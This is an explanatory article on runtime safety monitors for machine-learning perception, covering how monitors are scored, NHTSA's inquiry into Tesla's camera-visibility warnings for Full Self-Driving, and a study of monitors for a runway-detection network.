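# Why runtime monitors for safety-critical machine learning may not be robust

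## What a runtime monitor does and how it is judged

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning component, called the monitored model, while it operates and raises an alarm when there is reason to distrust the model's output. Engineers attach monitors to the neural networks that locate pedestrians for a car or choose a landing spot for a drone. The alarm triggers a fallback, a safe action such as braking, handing control to a human or switching to a simpler controller.

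A monitor is robust to the extent that its detection rate and false-alarm rate do not worsen when conditions change. The claim that such monitors may not be robust can refer to accidental or deliberate failures. The accidental version is that monitors degrade under conditions any deployed system will meet, such as fog, a noisy sensor, a typing error, or a kind of object missing from the training set. The deliberate version is that someone can defeat a monitor with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to cause a wrong output. The two versions need separate evidence, because a monitor that works in all weather could still fail under attack, and a successful laboratory attack is little evidence of how a car's monitor will perform in fog.

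In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) ran three monitors on 79 sets of test images that mixed ordinary pictures with new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, simulated weather or adversarial perturbations. They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always right), and concluded that the three were no more accurate than a random monitor. But scores varied widely between test sets. One monitor, which tries to reconstruct each image from what it learned in training, scored 0.81 at detecting heavy snow on German traffic signs and −0.28 at detecting thick fog on the same signs. Under adversarial perturbation of a general image set, two of the three scored below zero. The monitored model was a LeNet, a small and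 old design, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### Why critical systems have monitors at all

Older safety monitors apply short rules to simple measurements. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a person. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Such rules don't work for an emergency-braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, and no usable rule on a camera's raw pixel values can identify a person. The network that recognises pedestrians is then the only source of that information, so something has to check the network.

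Engineers would prefer to remove the errors before deployment, but the survey explains why they cannot. A network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, so there is no written specification against which to prove it correct. Its reasoning is hard to trace, and there are far too many possible images to test. A network can also be wrong with high confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) demonstrated this in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* by training a network to recognise handwritten digits and then giving it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network output a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

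Models also make errors on ordinary inputs. The image classifier in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures and about 6% of unaltered test pictures.

A monitor for a conventional system can often measure directly whether a safety condition holds, but a perception monitor has no such ground truth during operation, as Cheng and colleagues point out. If the network misses a pedestrian, no independent record shows that the pedestrian was there. Every perception monitor therefore relies on indirect signs of error. Designers establish the link between these signs and actual errors on the data they have, and much of the worry about robustness is that the link may not hold when the data change.

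### From input to fallback

For each camera image x, the model computes an output f(x), such as a box around a pedestrian. The monitor computes a score s(x) from the image, the network's internal values or its output. Here, a higher score means more reason for suspicion. The designers fix a threshold t before deployment. If s(x) is above t, the monitor raises an alarm, written m(x) = 1, and the fallback takes over. Otherwise, m(x) = 0 and the vehicle acts on f(x).

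A monitor needs to detect failures quickly. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception system that processes ten frames a second and fails to register an object. At 50 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres between frames, so a monitor that needs five frames to detect the failure uses up seven metres of braking distance. Monitoring can also take up much of the processing time. In the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, the monitors accounted for about 96% of the processing time per image, though the authors thought the monitors could be made faster.

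Most studies do not address what the system should do after an alarm, according to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues. The usual idea is to switch to a simpler controller, but for a camera-guided vehicle it is hard to build one that does not also depend on machine learning. Often the only remaining options are to hand control to a human driver or apply the emergency brake. A sudden handover is dangerous when the driver has little time to react, and a hard stop on a motorway is also dangerous. A false alarm can therefore be dangerous as well as inconvenient, and the usual scoring of monitors tends to leave out that danger.

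### Bad conditions, unfamiliar inputs and plain errors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing monitors into three groups by what they target.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. For a network that finds the runway in a picture taken during landing, Dario and colleagues list limits on the aircraft's position and angle, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and clear daylight without fog or rain. An ODD monitor checks current conditions against such a list.

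An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those on which the model trained. Under covariate shift, the look of the inputs changes while their meaning stays the same, as when snow falls or a lens blurs. Under semantic shift, the content changes: an overturned truck, pedestrians in winter coats for a detector that trained on summer pictures, or a dog on the road for a network whose list of classes has no dogs. (The survey puts the dog under a separate heading, novelty, because a network without the class cannot give the right answer at all.)

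The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Guérin and colleagues write it as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the true answer. An out-of-model-scope input is one that the model gets wrong. The scope is specific to one network, and retraining usually changes it.

These sets overlap without coinciding, as single images make plain:

- A runway in light haze violates the ODD, yet the network may still draw its box in the right place.
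- A photograph of a cat, brightened until it is mostly glare, looks like nothing in the training set. At that level of brightening the classifier of Guérin and colleagues was right on only 38% of test pictures, but it still labelled this one "cat".
- An unaltered photograph of a frog, of the same kind as the training pictures, came out as "ship".

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs would raise a false alarm on the cat and let the frog through. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch, since even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors. They add that the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. For example, doubling the brightness of the test pictures lowers the model's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Researchers can check the model's predictions against the pictures' labels, but they have no definitive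 way to decide whether the brightened pictures count as out of distribution.

Papers define these terms differently. Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine the input data alone. They call any method that uses the network's internal values or outputs a model-scope monitor, even if its inventors called it something else. They draw this distinction because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual input or from the network processing a normal input incorrectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" for an input that fails to activate the internal features on which the network's answer is known to depend. This definition is a theory of why an answer should be distrusted, and a test set cannot check it as directly as it can check whether the answer is correct.

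### What a monitor can read

Other sensors offer the most independent evidence. Position and attitude sensors can show that an aircraft has left its permitted approach path. A laser scanner's readings can conflict with a network's map of the road, and a second camera can reveal an object that the network missed in the first camera's image. The survey rates these methods highly for tasks that involve geometry. Simple sensor signals don't help with purely semantic questions, such as which road sign is in view. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for three-dimensional object detection, adds that extra sensors installed only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles.

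Input statistics take less computation by comparison. A monitor can compare an image's brightness or contrast with the range in the training set. It can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and treat a large rebuilding error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Simple statistics pick up sensor defects and bad light but miss new kinds of object. They also don't reflect the model's strengths and weaknesses, because they are calculated without using the model.

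Activations, the numbers that a neural network computes in its internal layers, reflect how the model has processed the input. The box monitor that Cheng and colleagues describe shows the principle. For each neuron i in a chosen layer, the designers record the smallest and largest value over the training data and widen the range by a small margin δ:

[min_i − δ, max_i + δ]

During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside its range. A single box can enclose large regions with no training points, so later versions draw several smaller boxes around clusters of those points. Other methods record only which neurons are on or off, or measure how far the whole set of values lies from the training average, allowing for how neurons vary together (the Mahalanobis distance). Which layer to read remains an open question, and the survey found that the best choice differs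 between datasets. It is also unclear whether activations improve prediction once a monitor already has the vehicle's state and planned path, a question that *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as underexplored.

Confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. A classifier turns its raw outputs z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and a monitor can raise an alarm when the largest p_i is low. Without adjustment, this works poorly on the clothing pictures. Dividing every z by a constant larger than 1 before applying softmax, which is called temperature scaling, makes the probabilities more even. With a constant of 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could filter out much of the clothing while keeping performance on digits. According to the survey, confidence methods look promising for detecting unfamiliar inputs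 but less so for detecting the model's actual errors.

A monitor can also run several networks on the same image and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a possible error. This requires several computations per image, which a small onboard computer may not manage. Checking consistency over time takes less computation. A pedestrian should not vanish and reappear between frames, so a monitor can flag detections that do. However, this check cannot catch a pedestrian whom the network never detects.

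Ferreira and colleagues do not rank these options in their survey, because evaluation methods differ and experimental results conflict. They are more definite about attacks, concluding that adversarial inputs are likely to fool generic monitors and require dedicated ones. That seems right, particularly for monitors that use confidence or activations. Both signals are computed from the same altered image that misleads the model, so an attacker who chooses the alteration also has some influence over the monitor's score.

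### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

A useful monitor has to catch errors without stopping the system all the time. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that keep these effects apart. Write S for the safety that follows from acting on an output, M for the progress of the mission, f for the model alone, (f, m) for the model with its monitor, and f* for a model that is always right. Averaging over the inputs the system will meet, weighted by how likely they are:

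- Safety gain = average of S(f, m) − S(f)
- Residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f, m)
- Availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f, m)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. When every output is either right or wrong and every error counts the same, the measures become fractions of all n inputs: errors caught / n, errors missed / n, and correct outputs wrongly rejected / n. Dario and colleagues use this form.

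In a hypothetical case, a model gets 200 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Its monitor catches 100 of those errors and raises 300 false alarms.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| No alarm | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The safety gain is 100/1,000 = 0.10, the residual hazard is also 0.10, and the availability cost is 300/1,000 = 0.30. Coverage, the share of the model's dangerous errors that the monitor catches, is one half, but that figure alone makes the monitor look better than it is. Only one alarm in four is correct, and rejecting 400 inputs at random would catch 80 errors on average, just 20 fewer than the monitor catches. The monitor lowers the error rate among the outputs that the system still acts on from 20% to 17%.

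Counting every error equally is a strong assumption, because mistaking a 30 speed-limit sign for a 20 is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30. Guerin and colleagues showed how much the way errors are counted matters, using a simulated car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian ahead. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detections were plausible from frame to frame, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults. Scored image by image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Scored by what happened to the car, the figures were 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those, but the car lost 80% of its driving time because a single false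 alarm ended the trip. The safety figures are rough, since they rest on only about eight accidents, but the loss of driving time is too large to be due to chance.

Safety gain can be negative. In the same paper's drone example, the monitor sometimes rejected a safe landing zone when no other was available.

### Why a good score does not supply a good threshold

The true-positive rate is the share of errors that trigger an alarm (100 of 200 in the invented case), and the false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that do (300 of 800). Many studies avoid choosing a threshold when they report results. One common measure is the true-positive rate when the threshold is set to give a false-positive rate of, say, 5%. Another is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in full) that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability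 that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, so it is 0.5 for a monitor that scores at random and 1 for one that perfectly separates errors from correct outputs.

At ten frames a second, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the model errs once in 1,000 outputs and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, only about one in 57 alarms will be correct. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't account for how rare errors are.

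The AUC also doesn't show what happens when scores drift. Suppose that in clear weather correct outputs score between 1 and 3 and errors between 4 and 6, so a threshold of 3.5 separates them perfectly. Adding or subtracting 3 from every score leaves the AUC at 1. But if fog adds 3, every output is above the threshold and the car will not move. If some other change subtracts 3, every error falls below the threshold and the monitor accepts it.

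Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They exposed 24 combinations of image set, network and monitoring method to nine threats: three sources of new classes, three changes of image quality and three adversarial attacks. For each combination and threat, they tuned the monitor's threshold on clean images alone, on clean images plus the coming threat, on clean images plus the eight other threats, and on everything together. Thresholds tuned on clean images plus the coming threat did best. For a designer who does not know what is coming, tuning on clean images alone worked better than adding the eight other threats on one balanced measure and about equally well on another, apparently because a broad mixture of threats spreads the scores so widely that the resulting threshold suits none of them.

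This weakens much of the published evidence, as the authors observe, because many evaluations either report only the AUC or tune on samples of the same threat they then test. A designer who had such samples would normally add them to the model's training data, and the monitor is meant for threats that nobody sampled. The experiment used small benchmark images, and its main comparison rests on rankings across 216 cases. It gives good reason to expect that a threshold set without knowledge of the threat will perform worse, but it does not measure how much protection a particular car or aircraft would lose.

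## Tesla's warning system for poor camera visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to see the road, and a human driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla added separate software, the degradation detection system, to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. FSD is the monitored model, the degradation detection system is the monitor, and the driver is the fallback. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the monitor is defective. It alleges that the monitor failed on public roads, with no attacker involved.

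### How the inquiry narrowed to the monitor

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. It developed the degradation detector as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the inquiry.

NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crashes, which it describes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The agency worded the alleged defect broadly, as a failure of the "system engineering controls" to react appropriately. That could refer to the driving software, the monitor or both.

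On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. It had also reworded the alleged defect as a failure of the degradation detector to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The agency must complete the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

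NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources. General rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. But the agency describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so a monitor that cannot cope with them has a problem in everyday driving.

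### Missed warnings and late ones

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the impaired visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes with the same pattern. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Missed warnings and late warnings need different fixes. The system may fail to warn because its threshold is too high or because its training data contained too little fog. It may warn late because its software waits for several bad frames before reacting, or because there is a delay between recognising the problem and telling the driver. NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes involved a missed warning and how many involved a late one.

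Tesla has since updated the monitor. It started work on the update on 28 June 2024, a day after reporting the fatal crash to the agency and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It said its concerns applied to the updated system as well as the original.

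The three-in-nine figure is not an estimate of the new monitor's coverage, because all nine cases ended in a crash under whatever software the cars had at the time. They don't show how the update would perform where the old monitor had worked.

### How early an alarm has to come

A warning is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time and road. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and press the brake, and the car then slows at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

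d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 30 × 2.5 + 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 75 + 64 ≈ 140 metres

An alert 140 metres from the obstacle is therefore just early enough. If the alert comes at 100 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at about 23 m/s. If it comes at less than 75 metres, the car hits at full speed because the driver has not had time to brake. The car travels another 30 metres for each second that the monitor takes to react.

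These figures are illustrative and describe a hard case. If the vehicle ahead is moving steadily at 20 m/s, the same driver needs a gap of only about 32 metres, because the two cars are closing at 10 m/s. The figures still show why any assessment of a monitor's robustness should include its speed. A monitor may eventually detect both thin and thick dust, but if it takes three seconds longer to detect thin dust, a car at 30 m/s travels another 90 metres before the driver is warned.

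This is the subject of Request 7 in the July letter, where NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

The first and third together give the delay before the driver learns of the problem. The last determines whether anyone is in control during the handover. If FSD disengages one second after the alert and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the car travels 45 metres with neither fully in control. So the agency asks what braking, slowing or steering the car does at or before disengagement. It also asks Tesla to list the conditions that the system recognises but drives through, and those it cannot recognise.

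Slowing down matters because even a prompt alert may come too late. In fog that limits sight to 100 metres, a car at 30 m/s cannot stop in time for a stationary object even if the alert comes the moment the object appears. On the assumptions above, the car can stop in time only at about 24 m/s or less. Unlike a monitor that detects missed objects, one that detects fog can raise the alarm before there is anything to hit, but it loses that advantage if it reacts only when a crash is imminent.

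The 2.5 seconds also depend on the driver noticing the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety testing. A driver looking away from the screen could hear a chime but might miss a yellow message, even if the monitor detected the problem correctly and on time.

Frame-by-frame scoring can hide all of this. For example, suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and the monitor detects a 60-second stretch of fog after three seconds but misses three patches of glare that last three seconds each. It flags 570 of 690 impaired frames, or 83%, but warns the driver in only one of four episodes. The short episodes could easily be more dangerous, since the driver has had no time to become wary.

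### A monitor that shares the model's cameras

FSD relies only on cameras to see the road, so its monitor has no radar readings to check them against. Whether this matters probably depends on what is impairing the view. When low sun turns half the image white, the image itself is good evidence of trouble, and the monitor can raise an alarm without detecting what is behind the glare. Thin dust or fog is harder because distant objects fade first while the nearby road stays sharp, so a pale patch ahead could be empty air or could hide a lorry. The driving software may miss the lorry, and a monitor that examines the same patch may find nothing wrong, but a radar echo would reveal it.

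The crashes in which FSD lost the vehicle ahead and the monitor also failed fit this explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A crash is most likely when both the model and the monitor fail, so crash records would contain many double failures even if the two failed independently. Only data from ordinary driving could show whether the monitor's misses are statistically dependent on the model's errors.

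Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar. In a public post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also sent private messages to the editor of the trade site Electrek, according to its article *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed and that adding ordinary radar would make the car less safe. The editor replied that suitable radars were already available.

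Musk's argument is stronger for driving than for monitoring. A noisy radar used for driving decisions can make a car brake unnecessarily. A radar that only checks the cameras need not affect normal driving. It would still cause false alarms if it were noisy, and it would make every car more expensive.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks for, among other things, everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, so Electrek is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly contains an analysis in radar's favour.

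False alarms have also been a practical concern for Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that, on the same day as the July letter, the agency closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard. That decision did not concern visibility warnings, so it is only weak evidence that Tesla could tolerate a more sensitive monitor. The agency has also asked what Tesla changed from April 2023 onwards to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether detection suffered as a result. A higher threshold would reduce false braking and could also produce the missed and late warnings in the crash reports, but no public evidence establishes that Tesla raised its threshold.

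Tesla has since added an automatic backup that also depends on cameras. From September 2026, FSD can take over from a driver to avoid an imminent collision. The feature uses the existing vision software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), so glare that hides a vehicle from FSD could plausibly hide it from this feature too. Tesla has not published how often it expects the feature to intervene or how it will handle false positives.

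### Tesla's defence

Tesla's main answer is that the driver is responsible. According to an email enclosed with NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), Tesla emphasised at a briefing in April 2024 that the car is not autonomous and that drivers must remain vigilant and in full control. On this view, the driver is the main protection and the warning is an extra. This has some merit, since anyone looking through the windscreen can see thick fog without a warning.

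But a driver can see fog without knowing how much of the road FSD can still interpret. The nine crashes suggested to NHTSA that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. The agency also objects that Tesla's publicity undermines its own instructions. It has asked Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe that have little reason to take over when visibility drops.

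Tesla checks that drivers are paying attention, mainly with a camera in the cabin. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. This is a problem for a system that struggles with glare, because drivers facing a low sun are the most likely to put on sunglasses. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, makes the check available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The notes reproduced there do not mention visibility warnings.

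A car with nobody at the wheel cannot rely on a driver's supervision for safety. When Tesla was preparing its robotaxi service, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) how the cars would cope with glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, and whether the approach would differ if visibility became poor during a ride. An operator can refuse to start a trip in fog, but a car that encounters fog during a trip needs its own fallback.

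In its defence, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the companion document that closed the preliminary stage, recounts this claim. If Tesla is right, the monitor will have fewer glare episodes to catch, which would be better than improving the warning. The claim does not extend to fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

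A monitor can also become less reliable if the images change after engineers set its threshold. The agency appears to have this in mind, as it has asked Tesla whether photon counting led to new thresholds for two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the components' training and test data contained.

### How often the warnings worked

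No public document gives the number of times the monitor successfully warned a driver, since a driver who takes over in time produces no crash report. The monitor's success rate therefore can't be calculated from the nine crashes. If it faced 18 situations that would otherwise have ended in a crash, it caught half of them, and if it faced 9,000, it caught 99.9%. If the agency has described the crashes correctly, they do show that the monitor can miss common conditions on real roads or react to them too late.

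The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, in which case the company's automated reporting receives nothing.

Tesla's general safety statistics don't measure how well its visibility monitor works. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that Teslas travel roughly 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million when people drive them manually with active safety features. These averages cover all conditions, and dense fog and blinding glare make up a small part of most people's driving, so FSD could have a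 good overall record even if its visibility monitor were poor.

NHTSA's July letter asks for the missing counts of true and false positives and negatives for both Vision Failsafe components, along with their thresholds. It also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash. Even complete counts would need careful interpretation, because they could come from a test set with little of the dust or glare found in the crashes.

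Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and the company can ask the agency to keep parts of it confidential. News coverage up to 5 December 2026 shows no published reply, agency finding or recall over the visibility warnings, so the defect remains an allegation.

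## Monitors for a runway detector under fog, blur and noise

NHTSA is still asking Tesla how often its visibility monitor is right and how often it is wrong. Dario and colleagues have published such counts for a landing system. They attached three monitors to a network that finds the runway in pictures of the view from an approaching aircraft, then measured what the monitors caught and missed on clean pictures and on pictures with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. The pictures are synthetic, so the results are only indirect evidence about real landings, but the researchers know the correct answer for every picture, including the ones where a monitor worked.

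A vision-based landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the camera image. It needs no radio equipment on the ground and does not rely directly on satellite navigation (*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, 2026). But with a typical approach and camera, misplacing the runway's corners by more than two pixels can put the position estimate off by hundreds of metres, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*.

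### The detector and what counts as an error

The monitored model is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a rectangle around each runway it finds. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The images come from a dataset that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LARD*. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway to find in each.

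A rectangle counts as correct if its overlap with the true one is at least 0.7 of the area that the two cover together. Most applications require only 0.5. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a wrong rectangle, so some of the errors are rectangles that a more lenient test would accept.

By this standard the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the clean images, or about 447 of them. (The paper also reports that it found 78.1% of the runways, which would imply at least 21.9% errors. The authors do not explain the mismatch, but it is too small to affect what follows.)

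### Position and attitude rules

The first monitor checks where the aircraft is and which way it is pointing. It never looks at the image. It accepts an approach only if all six of these values are in range:

- distance to the runway: 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres)
- descent path: 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below horizontal
- sideways angle from the runway's line: up to 4 degrees
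- roll: up to 10 degrees either way
- pitch: from 8 degrees nose-down to level
- yaw: up to 10 degrees either way

Fixed rules like these are much easier to verify than a neural network, but they are incomplete. The written operational design domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, and the monitor cannot check this because the dataset has no weather records. The monitor also needs a position from a source such as GPS. If the camera system is meant to work when satellite navigation fails, the monitor could lose its main input just when the aircraft most needs the camera.

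Flight tests provide evidence that such rules can help. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone over mannequins to test a network designed to detect people on an air taxi's landing pad. They used the training data and engineering judgement to set limits of 20 to 50 metres for height, 10 m/s for speed and 10 degrees for camera tilt. They deliberately broke these limits on some of the twelve flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

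On a sample of 587 images from all the flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. On the images within the limits, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins. The improvement is large, but a landing system that misses 13% of people would still be dangerous. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the rules would have discarded.

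### Ranges for brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The second monitor looks at the image but not at the network. It is based on the work of Torens and colleagues, who compute four numbers between 0 and 1 for each image:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255, the maximum.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey levels are spread, and stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
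- Edge amount is the share of pixels that still have a value of at least 25 after a filter has picked out abrupt changes between neighbours.

Dario and colleagues compute the same four properties for every training image and fit a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to each property's values. They then cut off the most extreme values, for instance 1% of them. During operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four values falls in a cut-off region.

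In the drone tests, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge amount was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it. A monitor that used the edge amount could have separated the taped and untaped images perfectly, while one that used only the other three statistics would probably have missed the blur.

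### Boxes around the network's own values

The third monitor reads the detector's activations and uses the box method described earlier, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) proposed in *Outside the Box*. Here, "box" means a range of activation values and "rectangle" means the outline that the detector draws on the image.

For each rectangle the detector draws on a training image, Dario and colleagues record the values in the last layer before the output. They keep only the values from correct detections, group them into clusters, and put a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a detection whose values fall inside any of these boxes. Including values from wrong detections would stretch the boxes and let similar errors through. Guérin and colleagues had found that removing the model's errors from the training data makes monitors better.

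Henzinger and colleagues give a small example with two neurons. Five training inputs of one class produce the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The tightest box around these values runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts it if it produces (0.03, 0.35) but raises an alarm if it produces (0.20, 0.35).

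The check needs only two comparisons per neuron for each box, and the detector needs no retraining. In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) added boxes to a larger object detector, with a run-time overhead of 1.65%.

### Results on clean images

The three monitors run in series, with position rules first, then image statistics, then activations. The system rejects an image that fails any check. The table gives errors caught (safety gain), errors missed (residual hazard) and correct outputs rejected (availability cost) as percentages of all 2,212 images. The last column, derived from the other figures, gives the error rate among the images that the system would still use.

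| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. On the images that passed, the detector's error rate was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% without monitoring.

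Two of the monitors did little better than chance. The position rules caught about 102 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 92. The image-statistics monitor caught about 91, compared with about 85 for random rejection. Differences this small could easily be luck. The activation monitor caught about 88 errors, compared with 47 for random rejection, so its alarms did help identify when the detector was wrong.

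This is a harsh way to judge the position rules, which are meant to keep the system within its intended conditions, not to predict individual errors. A fifth of the test images lie outside the permitted approach, where an aircraft on a normal landing would seldom be, so the rules would probably reject a smaller share of correct detections in service. But the other two monitors rejected about 24% of the correct detections even among images inside the permitted approach.

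It is less clear why the rules helped so much in the drone tests but so little here. The drone flights broke the limits by a wide margin, and a person seen from 80 metres is only a few pixels across. The runway images outside the limits may have been closer to the ones inside.

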